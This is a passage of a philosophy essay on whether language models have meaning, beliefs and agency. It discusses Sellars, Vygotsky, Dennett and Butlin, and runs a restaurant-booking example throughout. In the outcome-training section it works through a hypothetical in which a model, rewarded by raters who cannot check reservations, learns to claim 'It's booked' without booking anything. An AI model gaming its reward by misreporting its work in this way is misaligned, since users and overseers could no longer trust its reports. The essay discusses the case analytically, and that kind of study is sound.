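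In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread, which is the series of steps that carries on one conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the other options Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and a "virtual instance" of the model that may be spread over several machines. Chalmers calls the thread-bound entities "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system with the belief, whether or not it really has it. Congdon objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. A strict interpretivist would see no difference between the two.

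Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), suggest that a chatbot plays a character. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A model can answer whether the object is alive and whether it is bigger than a cat without having settled on any object. If the user gives up, the model names something that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think a model similarly keeps open a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than committing to one.

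An interpretivist can accept this and use the same method to test for belief. If we regenerate the end of a conversation many times and get a different object each time, the model had no belief about the object. If we ask where Balzac married and get Berdychiv nearly every time, it is still reasonable to say that the model believed he married there.

Calling a model's behaviour role play doesn't clearly show that it isn't action. An actor who plays a thief doesn't steal anything, because the jewels are fake and everyone on stage knows it. But a model that plays a concierge and has access to a real booking service can reserve a real table. Shanahan and colleagues similarly point out that a victim of fraud would get little comfort from learning that the system was only playing a part. An actor also has plans apart from the role, and it is unclear whether a network has anything comparable.

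Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that there is a stable agent here at all. They argue that a normal agent has to meet four conditions. We can tell it apart from its surroundings, it stays the same agent during a task, it remains recognisable from one occasion to the next, and its statements and actions don't contradict each other. Language agents, they say, have trouble with all four because of the networks they are built on:

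- The network is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of one exchange when it handles the next.
- It is stochastic, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs.
- Small changes in wording can greatly change what it does.
- Everything reaches it as text, or as other data in the form of tokens, so it responds to descriptions of things and not to the things themselves.

Adding memory and tools helps, but Perrier and Bennett don't think it solves the problem. A memory file is just more text for the network to process, and the next output may contradict it. Two agents can share one network while using different memory files, or share some of the same memories, so the boundary between them is unclear. Perrier and Bennett contrast such agents with people, whose bodies keep them the same whatever anyone writes about them, and with corporations, which persist through stable legal practices.

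These are real problems for anyone who has to rely on such a system. But statelessness is a feature of the network, and the agent doesn't have to be the network. A concierge who couldn't form new memories could still take a booking on Monday and change it on Tuesday, as long as she kept a log and followed it. Perrier and Bennett would say that a model may not follow its log reliably. That is true of some systems, but it is a matter of degree, and they agree that how much these problems matter is largely an empirical question. Identity over time also matters more for some purposes than others. If the couple want an apology on Tuesday for something that happened on Monday, they need to find the same agent, but an agent could have acted on Monday even if it can't be found on Tuesday.

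Chalmers's answer seems the most useful for the booking. Suppose that, while the system is still looking for a table, the company replaces the network with a newer one but keeps the conversation and the memory file. The new network will probably request half past eight. If the company instead keeps the old network and deletes the records, nothing will be looking for the couple's table. The goal stays with the thread and its records, although some network is needed to pursue it. This also makes the goal unusually easy to tamper with, because anyone who can edit the file could change "table for two" to "table for six". The system would then look for a bigger table, with no sign of having reconsidered.

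## The reply that fluency is rehearsal for meaning

Interpretivists answer the insufficiency objection by setting weaker requirements for agency than the critics do. People who make the rehearsal reply can accept the critics' requirements. They can even accept that a model's sentences mean nothing to it and that producing them isn't an action. They need only claim that producing them is practice in a skill that perception, action and correction could later turn into meaningful speech.

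Suppose the concierge took her job before she knew much English. In the week before her first shift, she repeated phrases from a recording every evening, including "It's booked." She wasn't telling anybody anything. On Monday, when a guest asked for a table, she had the words ready, and this time she used them to report a booking.

The reply combines ideas from several authors, mainly Wilfrid Sellars, Ludwig Wittgenstein, Lev Vygotsky and Daniel Dennett. All four were explaining how people come to talk and think. None of them claimed that a language model's output is practice for meaning, and parts of what they wrote count against the idea.

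### Learning rules without a language to learn them in

Sellars, an American philosopher who died in 1989, started from a puzzle about rules. English speakers aren't supposed to call red things green, or to say that it is raining and also that it isn't. It is natural to suppose that children learn English by learning to obey rules like these. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars argued that this can't be right:

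1. To obey a rule, and not just behave in a way that happens to fit it, one has to grasp the rule.
2. A rule about using the word "red" is itself a sentence, in a language that can talk about the word "red".
3. So a child would have to know that other language before she could learn English.
4. But she would have to learn the other language by obeying *its* rules, which she could grasp only in yet another language, and so on.
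5. So if learning a language were learning to obey its rules, nobody could ever learn one.

Parents correct children because of the rules, so the rules must influence how the children end up talking. It therefore doesn't help much to say that children just form habits that happen to fit the rules.

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, explained the connection by distinguishing the person who knows the rules from the person who conforms to them. His central idea is pattern-governed behaviour, which fits a pattern because fitting it was reinforced and deviations were weeded out, not because the individual intended to fit it. For example, natural selection shaped the signals bees give one another in this way, and trainers can shape behaviour the same way on purpose.

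The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* illustrates this with a dog. Its owner thinks that dogs ought to come when their owners call, realises that hers won't unless she trains it, and concludes that she ought to train it. The dog never learns that it ought to come, but it still comes because of the rule, since its owner trained it with that rule in mind.

Parents do something similar with words. They think a child ought to say "red" about red things, so they repeat the word, praise her when she gets it right and correct her when she doesn't. Eventually she says "This is red" when she sees something red, without having grasped a rule. The regress never starts, because only her parents need a language in which to think about the rules, and they already have one. (Who trained the first parents is a harder question, but language models don't face it, since they learn in a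 world full of speakers.)

According to Sellars, a child at first makes noises that sound like words, and we call them words only "by courtesy and anticipation". She begins to *say* things once she gets the hang of how the noises function in the language. Later she learns to think about words as well as things, and then she can criticise how other people talk, correct herself, and suggest better standards.

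Getting the hang of a language involves three kinds of move:

- **Entry transitions** go from perceiving to speaking. The concierge sees an empty table and says "There's a table free."
- **Moves within language** go from some sentences to others. She goes from "There's only one table left" and "Somebody has just taken it" to "We're full."
- **Exit transitions** go from speaking to acting. She says "I'll ring them now" and picks up the phone.

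Sellars thought that every language needs all three, and that the combinations speakers avoid matter more than the ones they produce. If a man is ready to declare seriously that it is raining and it is not raining, even when a lot depends on the weather, he has made the noises without saying that it is raining.

Sellars didn't regard perceiving, inferring or willing as actions, even in adults. A person can decide to look in the next room but can't decide to conclude that there is a burglar in it. This view helps the rehearsal reply, because it lets a child's words have meaning before she can use them to tell anyone anything. But it also separates meaning from agency. Sellars thought action depends on these more basic abilities, and a speaker who couldn't get from "I'll ring them now" to picking up the phone would never act on what she said.

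### Words that come before understanding

Wittgenstein reached a similar view of how children start. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined a builder who calls out "Slab!" to an assistant trained to bring one. Children learn such a language by training rather than explanation, because they don't yet have the words to understand an explanation. Wittgenstein complained that Saint Augustine had described children as if they were foreigners who already spoke another language.

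He was also willing to call repeating words after a teacher a language-game, his term for an activity that includes the use of words. And he doubted that there has to be a particular moment when practice becomes real use. A teacher may say that a pupil can now read aloud, but it may make no sense to ask which word was the first the pupil really read. If meaning develops in the same way, someone who makes the rehearsal reply doesn't have to identify a model's first meaningful sentence.

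Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, studied children who use words correctly without the ideas that adults attach to them. In the experiments he describes in *Thought and Language* (1934), children saw wooden blocks of different colours, shapes and sizes, with nonsense words written underneath. The experimenter turned over one block, showed the child its word, and asked for the other blocks with the same word. If the sample was a yellow triangle, a child might pick out all the triangles, as an adult would. Vygotsky called this result a pseudoconcept, because he concluded that the child was only matching how the blocks looked and had no general idea of a triangle.

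Vygotsky thought pseudoconcepts were common outside the laboratory too, because adults have already settled which things each word applies to. Children who choose for themselves group things more strangely. In one of his examples, a child says "quah" for a duck on a pond, then for any liquid, including his milk, then for a coin with an eagle on it, and finally for anything round like a coin. A child who learns "duck" from adults applies it to ducks, so the child and the adults understand each other, and nobody notices that they think differently. Vygotsky believed that this helps the child acquire the real concept, since the child already uses the word as if he had it.

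Pseudoconcepts are useful to both sides of the dispute about models. They show that people can easily mistake correct use for understanding, as critics of language models fear, but also that correct use without understanding can be a step toward understanding. However, the child with the blocks is correctly sorting physical objects. A base model has learned which words go with which other words, so at best it has something like a pseudoconcept of "duck" that isn't connected to actual ducks.

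In *Learning and Labeling*, Dennett (1993) guesses at how the step from using words to understanding them might work. He was responding to Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who asked what a neural network would need to use what it has learned in new ways. A network can learn subtle patterns from examples, but its knowledge is so tangled up in its connections that the network can't easily extract any of it and apply it elsewhere. They say the knowledge is in the system but isn't yet knowledge *to* the system.

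In Dennett's story, a mother tells her child, "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" To the child these are mostly sounds. The child starts habitually repeating them when she is near the stove, and perhaps in the bath. She comments on everything she does, mixing nonsense, words she half understands and words she fully understands. Dennett describes the early commentary as "mock exhortation, mock prohibition, mock praise, mock description", and thinks it matures into the genuine kinds.

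He suggests that the repetition helps because a word can become familiar before the child understands it, and can then work as a label. Somebody searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key can tick each box she has checked. A tick is better than a dent in the corner because she can be sure she made it. Similarly, a word is easy to recognise and doesn't blend in with everything else the child remembers about the stove, so the child can call it up later and think about what goes with it. A polar bear knows a great deal about snow, but Dennett thinks it can't consider snow in general, because it has no language to help it separate that idea from everything else it knows.

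Dennett called part of this story "laughably crude" and expected complications. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suspected that he had it backwards, and that children can learn language because they already have an inner ability to re-describe what they know. If Dennett is right, repeating words can help produce understanding in a language model, but if Clark and Karmiloff-Smith are right, repetition won't do much for a model that lacks this inner ability, no matter how many trillions of words it trains on.

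### Talking to nobody

Children do practise language when they aren't communicating, and researchers have recorded a lot of it. The classic study is *Language in the Crib* (1962), by the linguist Ruth Hirsch Weir. She recorded her son Anthony, aged about two and a half, as he talked to himself before falling asleep. Much of what he said resembles the drills in a language textbook. In one sequence he kept the beginning of a phrase and changed the end: "What color blanket. What color mop. What color glass." He also built phrases up, took them apart and played with their sounds. Deaf children learning to sign do something similar.

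Anthony was only one child, and his mother was a linguist. Children also do more than practise language when they talk in bed. *Change over time in the type and functions of crib speech* followed a girl from 46 to 50 months old, using 57 recordings of 45 minutes each from her daily nap or quiet time. Besides a category for practising language or literacy, the coders needed separate ones for make-believe dialogue, emotional content and talk that helped her regulate herself.

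Babies make speech-like sounds long before they have words. Researchers call these sounds "protophones", which include babbling but not crying or laughing. *Infant vocal category exploration as a foundation for speech development* reports an average of four or five protophones per waking minute during the first year, or 2,400 to 3,000 in a day with ten waking hours. More than 90% of them aren't directed at anybody.

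The share is lower when babies are in a laboratory with an adult. *Language Origins Viewed in Spontaneous and Interactive Vocal Rates* puts it at about 70%, judging by where the babies looked and how they timed their sounds. Long, Bowman and colleagues (2020), in *Social and endogenous infant vocalizations*, also recorded babies with their parents and found that most protophones were directed at no one. Babies can make these undirected sounds with a parent nearby, so the findings don't mean that babies vocalise most when they are alone, a claim that *Language Origins* treats with some doubt.

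Company still seems to affect how infants vocalise. According to *Perspectives on the origin of language*, they vocalise most when playing by themselves, but sound most like speakers when they take turns with someone. *Cross-species parallels in babbling* reports that caregivers simplify their speech when they respond to a baby's sounds, and that from about five months of age, babies expect an answer.

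It is harder to show that solitary practice improves language. Preschoolers who talk to themselves more tend to have stronger vocabulary growth, but *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* points out that nobody has established which causes which. Children who know more words also have more to say to themselves. Self-talk also has other uses. *Private speech* describes how people of any age talk to themselves more when they first struggle with a task and less as they improve. It would be odd for them to stop after mastering a puzzle if they were only practising speech.

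These studies support the rehearsal reply less than they seem to. They show that children produce a lot of speech and near-speech without trying to communicate, but neither the babbling baby nor Anthony was producing fluent sentences with no idea what they were about. The baby was practising only sounds, and Anthony knew what a blanket was. Vygotsky's work with blocks comes closer to such a case, but it concerns single words. Here, as with the patients who lost language, no human being seems to be in the position of a base model.

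### What the practice might be worth

People who compare fluency to rehearsal may be claiming very different things. The most cautious claim is that later training can reuse fluency as a resource. For this *resource claim* to be true of a model, learning to predict text has to make it easier for the model to learn other things, but its present outputs don't have to mean anything.

The resource claim is probably true. Suppose a developer took a network that had never seen any text and rewarded it only for confirmed reservations. At first it would choose tokens at random. If it had 50,000 tokens to choose from and only one sequence of ten would reserve a table, its chance of finding that sequence on a given try would be about 1 in 10⁴⁷. In practice, it would never get a reward to learn from. A fluent model that has seen thousands of such requests might get it right the first time. But fluency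 can be a resource without being rehearsal, just as a dictionary is a resource for tourists without rehearsing anything.

A bolder version is that fluency is a stage on the way to meaning. This *stage claim* requires that the model could acquire whatever it lacks, and that its existing skill would then become meaningful instead of being replaced by a new one. A soprano may sing Italian arias by ear for years without understanding a word. If she then learns Italian and finds that she already knows hundreds of phrases, the singing was a stage in learning it. If she has to start from the beginning, it wasn't, even if she ends up speaking Italian well.

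The boldest version is that a fluent model already takes part, to some degree, in a meaningful practice. For this *participation claim* to be true, the model's present outputs must count as moves in the practice, and the model must be at least somewhat sensitive to the standards people use to judge those moves. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne defend something close to this. According to *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (Sambrotta 2026), they hold that chatbots produce "proto-assertions" and occupy an intermediate position, like children who have just started to talk. Wittgenstein also lends the claim some support, since he was willing to count repeating words as a language-game, which allows for very simple ways of taking part.

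Sellars also offers some support. He held that what gives words their meaning can exist "merely at the level of uniformities" in a beginner who doesn't yet grasp any rules. But his uniformities include responding to things and acting on what one says, so a child who learned only which sentences follow which others wouldn't yet have what gives words their meaning.

### Who is rehearsing?

Practice doesn't require a learner who understands that she is practising. People normally rehearse to prepare for a performance, as the concierge did when she repeated "It's booked" so that she could say it to guests. A base model has no such plan, but babies don't babble in order to become good speakers either, and a toddler can take part in a swimming lesson without knowing that it is a lesson. Her parents know what the lesson is for. Likewise, developers train base models on text because they intend to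 use the result for something else.

The comparison also has a more specific problem, which is how models learn. Practice ordinarily means doing something and improving as a result. In pretraining, the network never continues from its own words, so it is less like an actor saying lines than a prompter who follows the script and guesses what comes next. When people later chat with the finished model, it produces whole replies but doesn't learn from them. Of the common kinds of training for language models, reinforcement learning is the closest to practice.

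Children also want things before they can talk. *Cross-species parallels in babbling* reports that babies sometimes use protophones, the early sounds that precede speech, to call for attention, complain or get help. Learning the word "milk" gives such a child a better way to ask, whereas a model that learns the word has nothing to ask for.

Vygotsky held that speech and thought have separate roots. Babies babble and cry before their speech expresses any thought, and they solve simple practical problems before they have words for them. At some point the two lines of development meet, and children can then think in words and express thoughts in speech. If a language model has only the line of speech, more practice at speaking won't connect its speech to thought.

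Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, argues that models have both fluency and agency. ZPD is Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child can do with an adult's help but not yet alone. Wallis thinks that continuing a sequence is a good model of how animals and infants decide what to do. To show this, he simulated a robot vacuum cleaner in a maze. The robot remembers which behaviours were available and which ones it chose, and it favours paths that it remembers leading to "eating". It finds its way without a map and, according to Wallis, without goals. On his view, language models already have this "primitive thinking", but people still need to teach them to think with symbols that stand for things.

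The robot does show that a system can do a lot by completing sequences. But its tokens record what it did in the maze, where Wallis designed it to give priority to eating, while a base model's tokens record what other people wrote. Wallis also describes how Soviet researchers showed an illiterate peasant a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log. When they suggested that the first three belonged together as tools, he insisted on including the log, because tools are no use without wood. Wallis concludes that such people used language to get work done, not to sort things into categories. That may be true, but the peasant had used real tools on real logs. If that work gave his words their meaning, a model trained only on text lacks that source of meaning.

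In Sellars's terms, a text-only model practises moves within language but has no entry or exit transitions. It can go from "There's only one table left" and "Somebody has just taken it" to "We're full" without being able to see a table or reserve one. A person can do without some of these transitions. Someone blind from birth can't say "That's red" in response to seeing a red thing, but she can talk sensibly about red wine and red traffic lights because she relies on people who can see them. She can also taste the wine and cross the road, whereas a text-only model has to rely on other people for every word.

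Sellars also warned against thinking that children learn language the way someone builds a layer cake, finishing one kind of expression before starting the next. The learner "gropes in all these dimensions simultaneously" and gradually masters them together. Sellars had in mind layers such as descriptive words, logical words and expressions of intention, but his warning also seems to apply to developers who train a model only on text before connecting it to the world. His account of how children learn doesn't prove that nothing could learn in a different order, but it does mean that supporters of the stage claim can't cite children as evidence that their order works.

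### Correction, cameras and tools

Nobody plays the parent's role in pretraining. Training on human feedback does involve people who know the rules, and Sellars's account fits them surprisingly well. These trainers think a model ought not to claim it has booked a table when it hasn't, so they conclude that they ought to mark down replies that make false claims. Training then reinforces some habits and weakens others. The rule can help explain the model's behaviour even if the model, like the dog, doesn't grasp it.

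Sambrotta thinks that this training still falls short of what children get. He follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas about inference and distinguished following a rule from merely behaving in a way that fits it. On this view, parents who correct a child treat her as having made a commitment that she must answer for. Sambrotta says that models respond only to statistical norms about which words occur together. He thinks these norms are completely different in kind from the norms of assertion, so he rejects the idea that responding to them is a partial grasp of assertion, or "proto-assertion".

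His claim about statistics describes pretraining better than it describes feedback. A rater who prefers "I can't make reservations" to a false "It's booked" rejects the second reply because it is wrong, not because its words rarely go together. If the model switches to the honest reply as a result, it has changed in response to that judgement. It may have learned only that raters dislike certain replies, but children also begin by learning what pleases their parents.

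Sambrotta's point about answerability is more persuasive. Nobody tells a model off for letting them down, or at least its training doesn't depend on anyone doing so. But parents treat babies as speakers long before the babies can answer for anything. In Wallis's example, a little girl called Amara wakes up and says something like "duck". Her grandfather decides that she wants to see the ducks and takes her to the pond. She may have said "yuk" about her nappy. Either way, she learns that the noise leads to ducks, so his interpretation helps give the word the meaning he assumed, even if he misheard her.

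People treat chatbots as speakers just as readily, but that isn't enough to make them speakers, since people treat cats this way too and cats don't learn to talk. It works with Amara because she enjoys the ducks, remembers the trip and wants to go again. Sellars's phrase was "by courtesy and *anticipation*", and we anticipate that children will become speakers because nearly all of them do. We would need some other reason to expect this of models.

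Human feedback also has a practical weakness: the rater may not be able to see what the model is talking about. When a mother says "Hot!", the stove is in front of both her and her child. A rater who can't see the restaurant's reservations can correct how the model talks about tables, but can't check whether what it says about a particular table is true.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no amount of correction would be enough. He thinks that only people decide whether a model's output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it has no practical standing unless people take it up. More capable models wouldn't change this. On his view, making a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge what one says and impose sanctions, and a system's behaviour can't show that it occupies one. He leaves open whether future institutions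 could give artificial systems such a position.

He is right that ability alone doesn't make anyone answerable, but it probably matters more than he suggests. We start holding children to promises at around the age when they can understand and keep them. If an institution treated a parrot as a party to its contracts, the parrot still wouldn't understand what it had agreed to. Being answerable may be a position that people have to grant, but they need reasons to grant it, and what a system can do is an obvious place to look for those reasons.

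Tools could supply the transitions that text-only practice lacks. If a model outputs "I'll try half past eight" and software then sends that request to the restaurant, the model has something like an exit transition. The restaurant's reply is less clearly an entry transition. The encyclopedia entry on Sellars classes responses to other people's words as moves within language, and getting a confirmation code is more like hearing "You're booked" than like seeing a table. The concierge also learns about most tables by phone, but she has seen and sat at many others. A camera in the dining room would be a better candidate for an entry transition, if the system learned to report a free table when there was one. How much feedback and tools change a model depends on the details of its training.

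### What the reply concedes

Anyone who makes the resource claim concedes the critics' whole case. Fluency can be useful for building an agent without making anything an agent, just as flour is useful for making bread but isn't bread. The critics are also right about the present if fluency is only a stage on the way to agency. A medical student is on the way to becoming a doctor but can't write prescriptions yet. If a chatbot is only rehearsing, it hasn't told the couple anything when it outputs "It's booked", and they still need to check with the restaurant.

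Only the participation claim contradicts any of the critics. If it is true, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong to say that every model output is meaningless, and Sambrotta is wrong to say that models respond to the wrong kind of norm. But it wouldn't refute the insufficiency objection, because a system could take part in a language in a small way, as a beginner does, without doing anything for a reason. And if a model with exit transitions does act, it acts because of those transitions, not because it is fluent.

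The reply doesn't rebut the objection, but it does change the question from whether a fluent system is already an agent to what else it would need to become one, and how much its fluency already contributes. Even if fluency isn't agency, it doesn't follow that fluency is a trick that has nothing to do with agency, as critics often suggest. The resource claim gives a good reason to reject that suggestion. A fluent model with a booking tool may need very little further training to reserve a table, while a network that has never seen text would need vastly more.

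Whether fluency is rehearsal for meaning depends on which critics are right about what the model lacks. If it lacks reliable connections to perception and action, engineers can try to supply them, and fluency can reasonably be seen as a stage toward meaning. If it needs a body that can go hungry, as enactive philosophers believe, then practice with text doesn't develop what is missing. Someone could still give a living machine a language model, which would save it years of learning to talk, but the machine's wants would have to come from something other than the model.

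## Whether outcome training, tools and memory turn a fluent model into an agent

Companies usually give a base model outcome training, tools and somewhere to keep notes, because customers want it to complete tasks as well as write about them. Critics and defenders of language models can agree that this adds something to fluency, but they disagree about whether it adds agency. The answer depends largely on what each kind of training rewards.

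### Imitating a booking and getting one

In pretraining, developers adjust the network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x_t is the token at position t in the training text, and x_<t is everything before it. p_θ(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The sum runs over every position in the text. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one given a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

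In outcome training, developers try to make a different quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E_{y ∼ p_θ}[R(y)]

Here y is the whole sequence of outputs the model produces during a task, including any tool calls, and y ∼ p_θ means that the sequence is drawn from the model's own probabilities. R(y) is the reward for that sequence. E is the average over all the sequences the model might produce and the ways a restaurant might respond to them.

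In the simplest version of outcome training, the model produces a sequence, and the training procedure makes its tokens more probable in proportion to the reward. Both kinds of training change token probabilities, but in outcome training the result determines how much each sequence counts.

Suppose the training text includes thousands of transcripts in which somebody asks an assistant to book a restaurant table. In 90% of them, the assistant replies "It's booked" without calling a tool. In the other 10%, it calls a booking tool, which succeeds 80% of the time. A perfect imitator calls the tool in 10% of conversations, so it books a table in 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of them. A model that always called the tool would be much more useful to the person asking, but it would imitate the transcripts less accurately and so have a higher loss.

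Now suppose developers give the model a reward of 1 for a confirmed reservation and 0 for anything else. If it calls the tool with probability *a*, its expected reward is 0.8*a*, which is highest when *a* is 1. After successful training, the model always calls the tool and books a table 80% of the time.

A different reward could make things worse. Suppose raters who can't see the restaurant's reservations reward replies for being convincing. They approve of "It's booked" 95% of the time, but of an honest "Sorry, they're full" only half the time. If the restaurant has a table 80% of the time, a model that always calls the tool and reports the result truthfully gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. A model that always says "It's booked" without calling the tool gets 0.95. Training would therefore reinforce saying "It's booked" without calling the tool, until the model no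 longer booked any tables.

Reinforcement learning connects a model's outputs to restaurants only if the reward depends on what happens at restaurants. Even then, booking ten times as many tables doesn't prove that the model is acting, since sharpening a knife also makes it work better without making it an agent. We need some reason to think that improving through training on outcomes does make something an agent.

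### A bird that eats red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning is what puts thought in charge. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's criterion as three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain kind of output when it is in that state.
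3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when there are red pellets in front of the bird. The bird pecks at a few, finds that they taste good, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it indicates red pellets. Dretske would say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it, and that it pecks because of what it thinks.

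Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself but accepts that the connection must come from learning.

His own complaint is that Dretske's criterion is still too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training compared its answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusted the network. AlexNet developed internal states that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to output "panda" in those states because of the correlation. It meets all three conditions, but it isn't pursuing anything. It has a function, as a heart does, but having a function doesn't make something an agent. By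 the same reasoning, a base model could meet Dretske's criterion just by learning when "It's booked" tends to come next.

Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it leads to. AlexNet's answer about one picture has no effect on which picture it gets next, and its training always supplies the correct answer. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next, so it can learn to take an action that brings no reward now because it makes a reward possible later.

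Q-learning, which researchers used to train a network to play Atari games, shows how this can happen. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it corrects the estimate by some fraction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that looks best there. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

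Suppose a booking system gets a reward of 0 for looking up a restaurant's free times and 1 for requesting one of them. Its estimates of future reward all start at 0, the discount factor γ is 1, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it looks up the times and requests one, its estimate for requesting rises to 0.5, but its estimate for looking them up stays at 0. The next time it looks them up, the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so that estimate rises to 0.25. With more practice, both estimates approach 1, and the system comes to look up free times because doing so leads to a table.

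Developers of language models mostly use other methods, but Butlin's argument doesn't depend on this method. He also counts systems as agents if they simply record how much reward followed each action and come to favour the actions that did best.

Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. A booking system of this kind might predict that the last table will be taken while the couple are deciding, compare that with reserving it at once, and reserve it. A reasoning model may write out such a comparison before it acts. But it could have learned to write comparisons from people who make them, so we also need to know whether changing the comparison would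 change what the model does.

### What happens when a model gets both

On Butlin's account, a base model isn't an agent. When people use the model, its outputs affect its later inputs, but this didn't happen in pretraining, so it had no chance to learn to exploit those effects.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests that base models may still get close to agency. It argues that a model predicting text sometimes forms rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and that these representations influence its output. To continue a message from the concierge, for example, it helps to represent her as wanting the couple to have dinner. But representing someone's desire in order to predict her next word is different from sharing it, just as a detective can work out what a murderer wants without wanting it too.

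Butlin would say that even a perfect imitation of an agent isn't an agent. He imagines a system trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. The reinforcement learner does these things because of what they lead to, but the copy does them only because they match its training data.

This is hard to accept. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the larger model learned to get tables through outcome training, and the small one copies it perfectly, even trying half past eight when eight is full. Neither the couple nor the restaurant could tell them apart, yet only the larger one would be an agent. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about people. If a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp, he thinks it wouldn't be an agent right away, because it wouldn't have learned anything.

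It seems better to treat a system's training history as evidence about whether it is an agent. A model trained on transcripts may have copied only the usual moves, and could fail when a restaurant asks something new. A model trained on outcomes has at least had to cope with whatever restaurants did. But if the model trained on transcripts copes equally well with everything, its training is a poor reason to deny that it is trying to get a table.

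Most current models have had both kinds of training. Butlin thinks that a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning from results explains more of what it does, and that it remains one after training ends. This suggests that some of a model's outputs could be actions while others aren't. In the booking example, the model called the tool 10% of the time just from imitation. After outcome training, it calls the tool because earlier calls got tables reserved. But the sentence "It's booked" comes after the reservation, so it can't affect whether there is one. If the reward depends only on the reservation, the model didn't learn to produce that sentence for its effects. In that case, the tool call would be an action, but the sentence probably wouldn't be.

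It is less clear whether training on human feedback makes a model an agent. If a chatbot gives one reply, gets a score and then starts again with an unrelated prompt, its situation resembles a multi-armed bandit problem. In these problems, a system has to learn which option earns the most reward, but its choice doesn't change what it faces next. Butlin doesn't generally count systems that solve them as agents. But each token in a reply changes the input for the next one. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on his later work, he thinks this makes chatbots trained this way agents at the level of tokens. This is a very limited kind of agency, since a model might output "Unfortunately" because it leads to the sort of sentence that raters like, without pursuing anything beyond the end of its reply.

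### Wants in a text file

A language agent can get goals without further training. Somebody writes them in a file, and software includes them in the prompt each time it calls the model for its next action.

The main example in *AI Wellbeing* is Smallville, a simulated town of characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character starts with a short biography that includes its goals. The software records what the character observes as English sentences in a "memory stream", and the model rates how important each memory is. From time to time, the model also draws general conclusions from these memories, and the software adds them to the stream. The model makes a plan for the character each day and can revise it if something unexpected happens. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their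 suggestions.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that such characters have real beliefs and desires, and that most leading theories of the mind support this. Interpretivists should agree, because without the goal of having a party it is hard to explain why the character had all those conversations. Philosophers who think beliefs are internal representations should agree too. On Jerry Fodor's version of this view, beliefs and desires must have causal powers and content that we can evaluate, for instance as true or false. Common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires must also be largely true of them. A stored sentence such as "The restaurant is full at eight" can be true or false, and it affects what the system does next. If the system also stores the goal of getting a table, it will normally try another time, as a person would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude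 that the characters' "language of thought is English". They don't say the same of a bare model, because it isn't clear that its desires are stable enough.

The English in the file can be misleading, though. Suppose the file contains "Get a table for four", but a programmer's software halves every number before the model reads it. The system will look for a table for two until it gets one. If it wants anything, it wants a table for two. This doesn't refute the argument, since the goal still has content and effects, but it means we can't find out what a language agent wants just by reading its files.

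*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language agents as a learned core connected to engineered software, with much of the control in symbols outside the core. This arrangement also differs from a brain, where prediction is built into layers of feedback control tuned by the consequences of action. Separating prediction from control makes agents easier to build and oversee, but can also make them oversensitive and create bottlenecks. The concierge's desire to find people tables developed along with her knowledge of how to do it, whereas a language agent gets its knowledge from training and its desire from whoever edits the file.

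Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a test for whether an agent is just a puppet. They say a marionette has no beliefs or desires, however lifelike it seems, because we have to explain everything it does by what the puppeteer thinks about its movements. They think the same is true of Microsoft, because when it sues somebody, a lawyer files the papers with the company's action in mind. The Smallville character passes the test because the researchers who gave it the goal of throwing a party didn't decide whom it would speak to or what it would say. A booking agent also passes if the couple only ask for a table, but it would fail if they dictated every message to the restaurant.

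### Radioman

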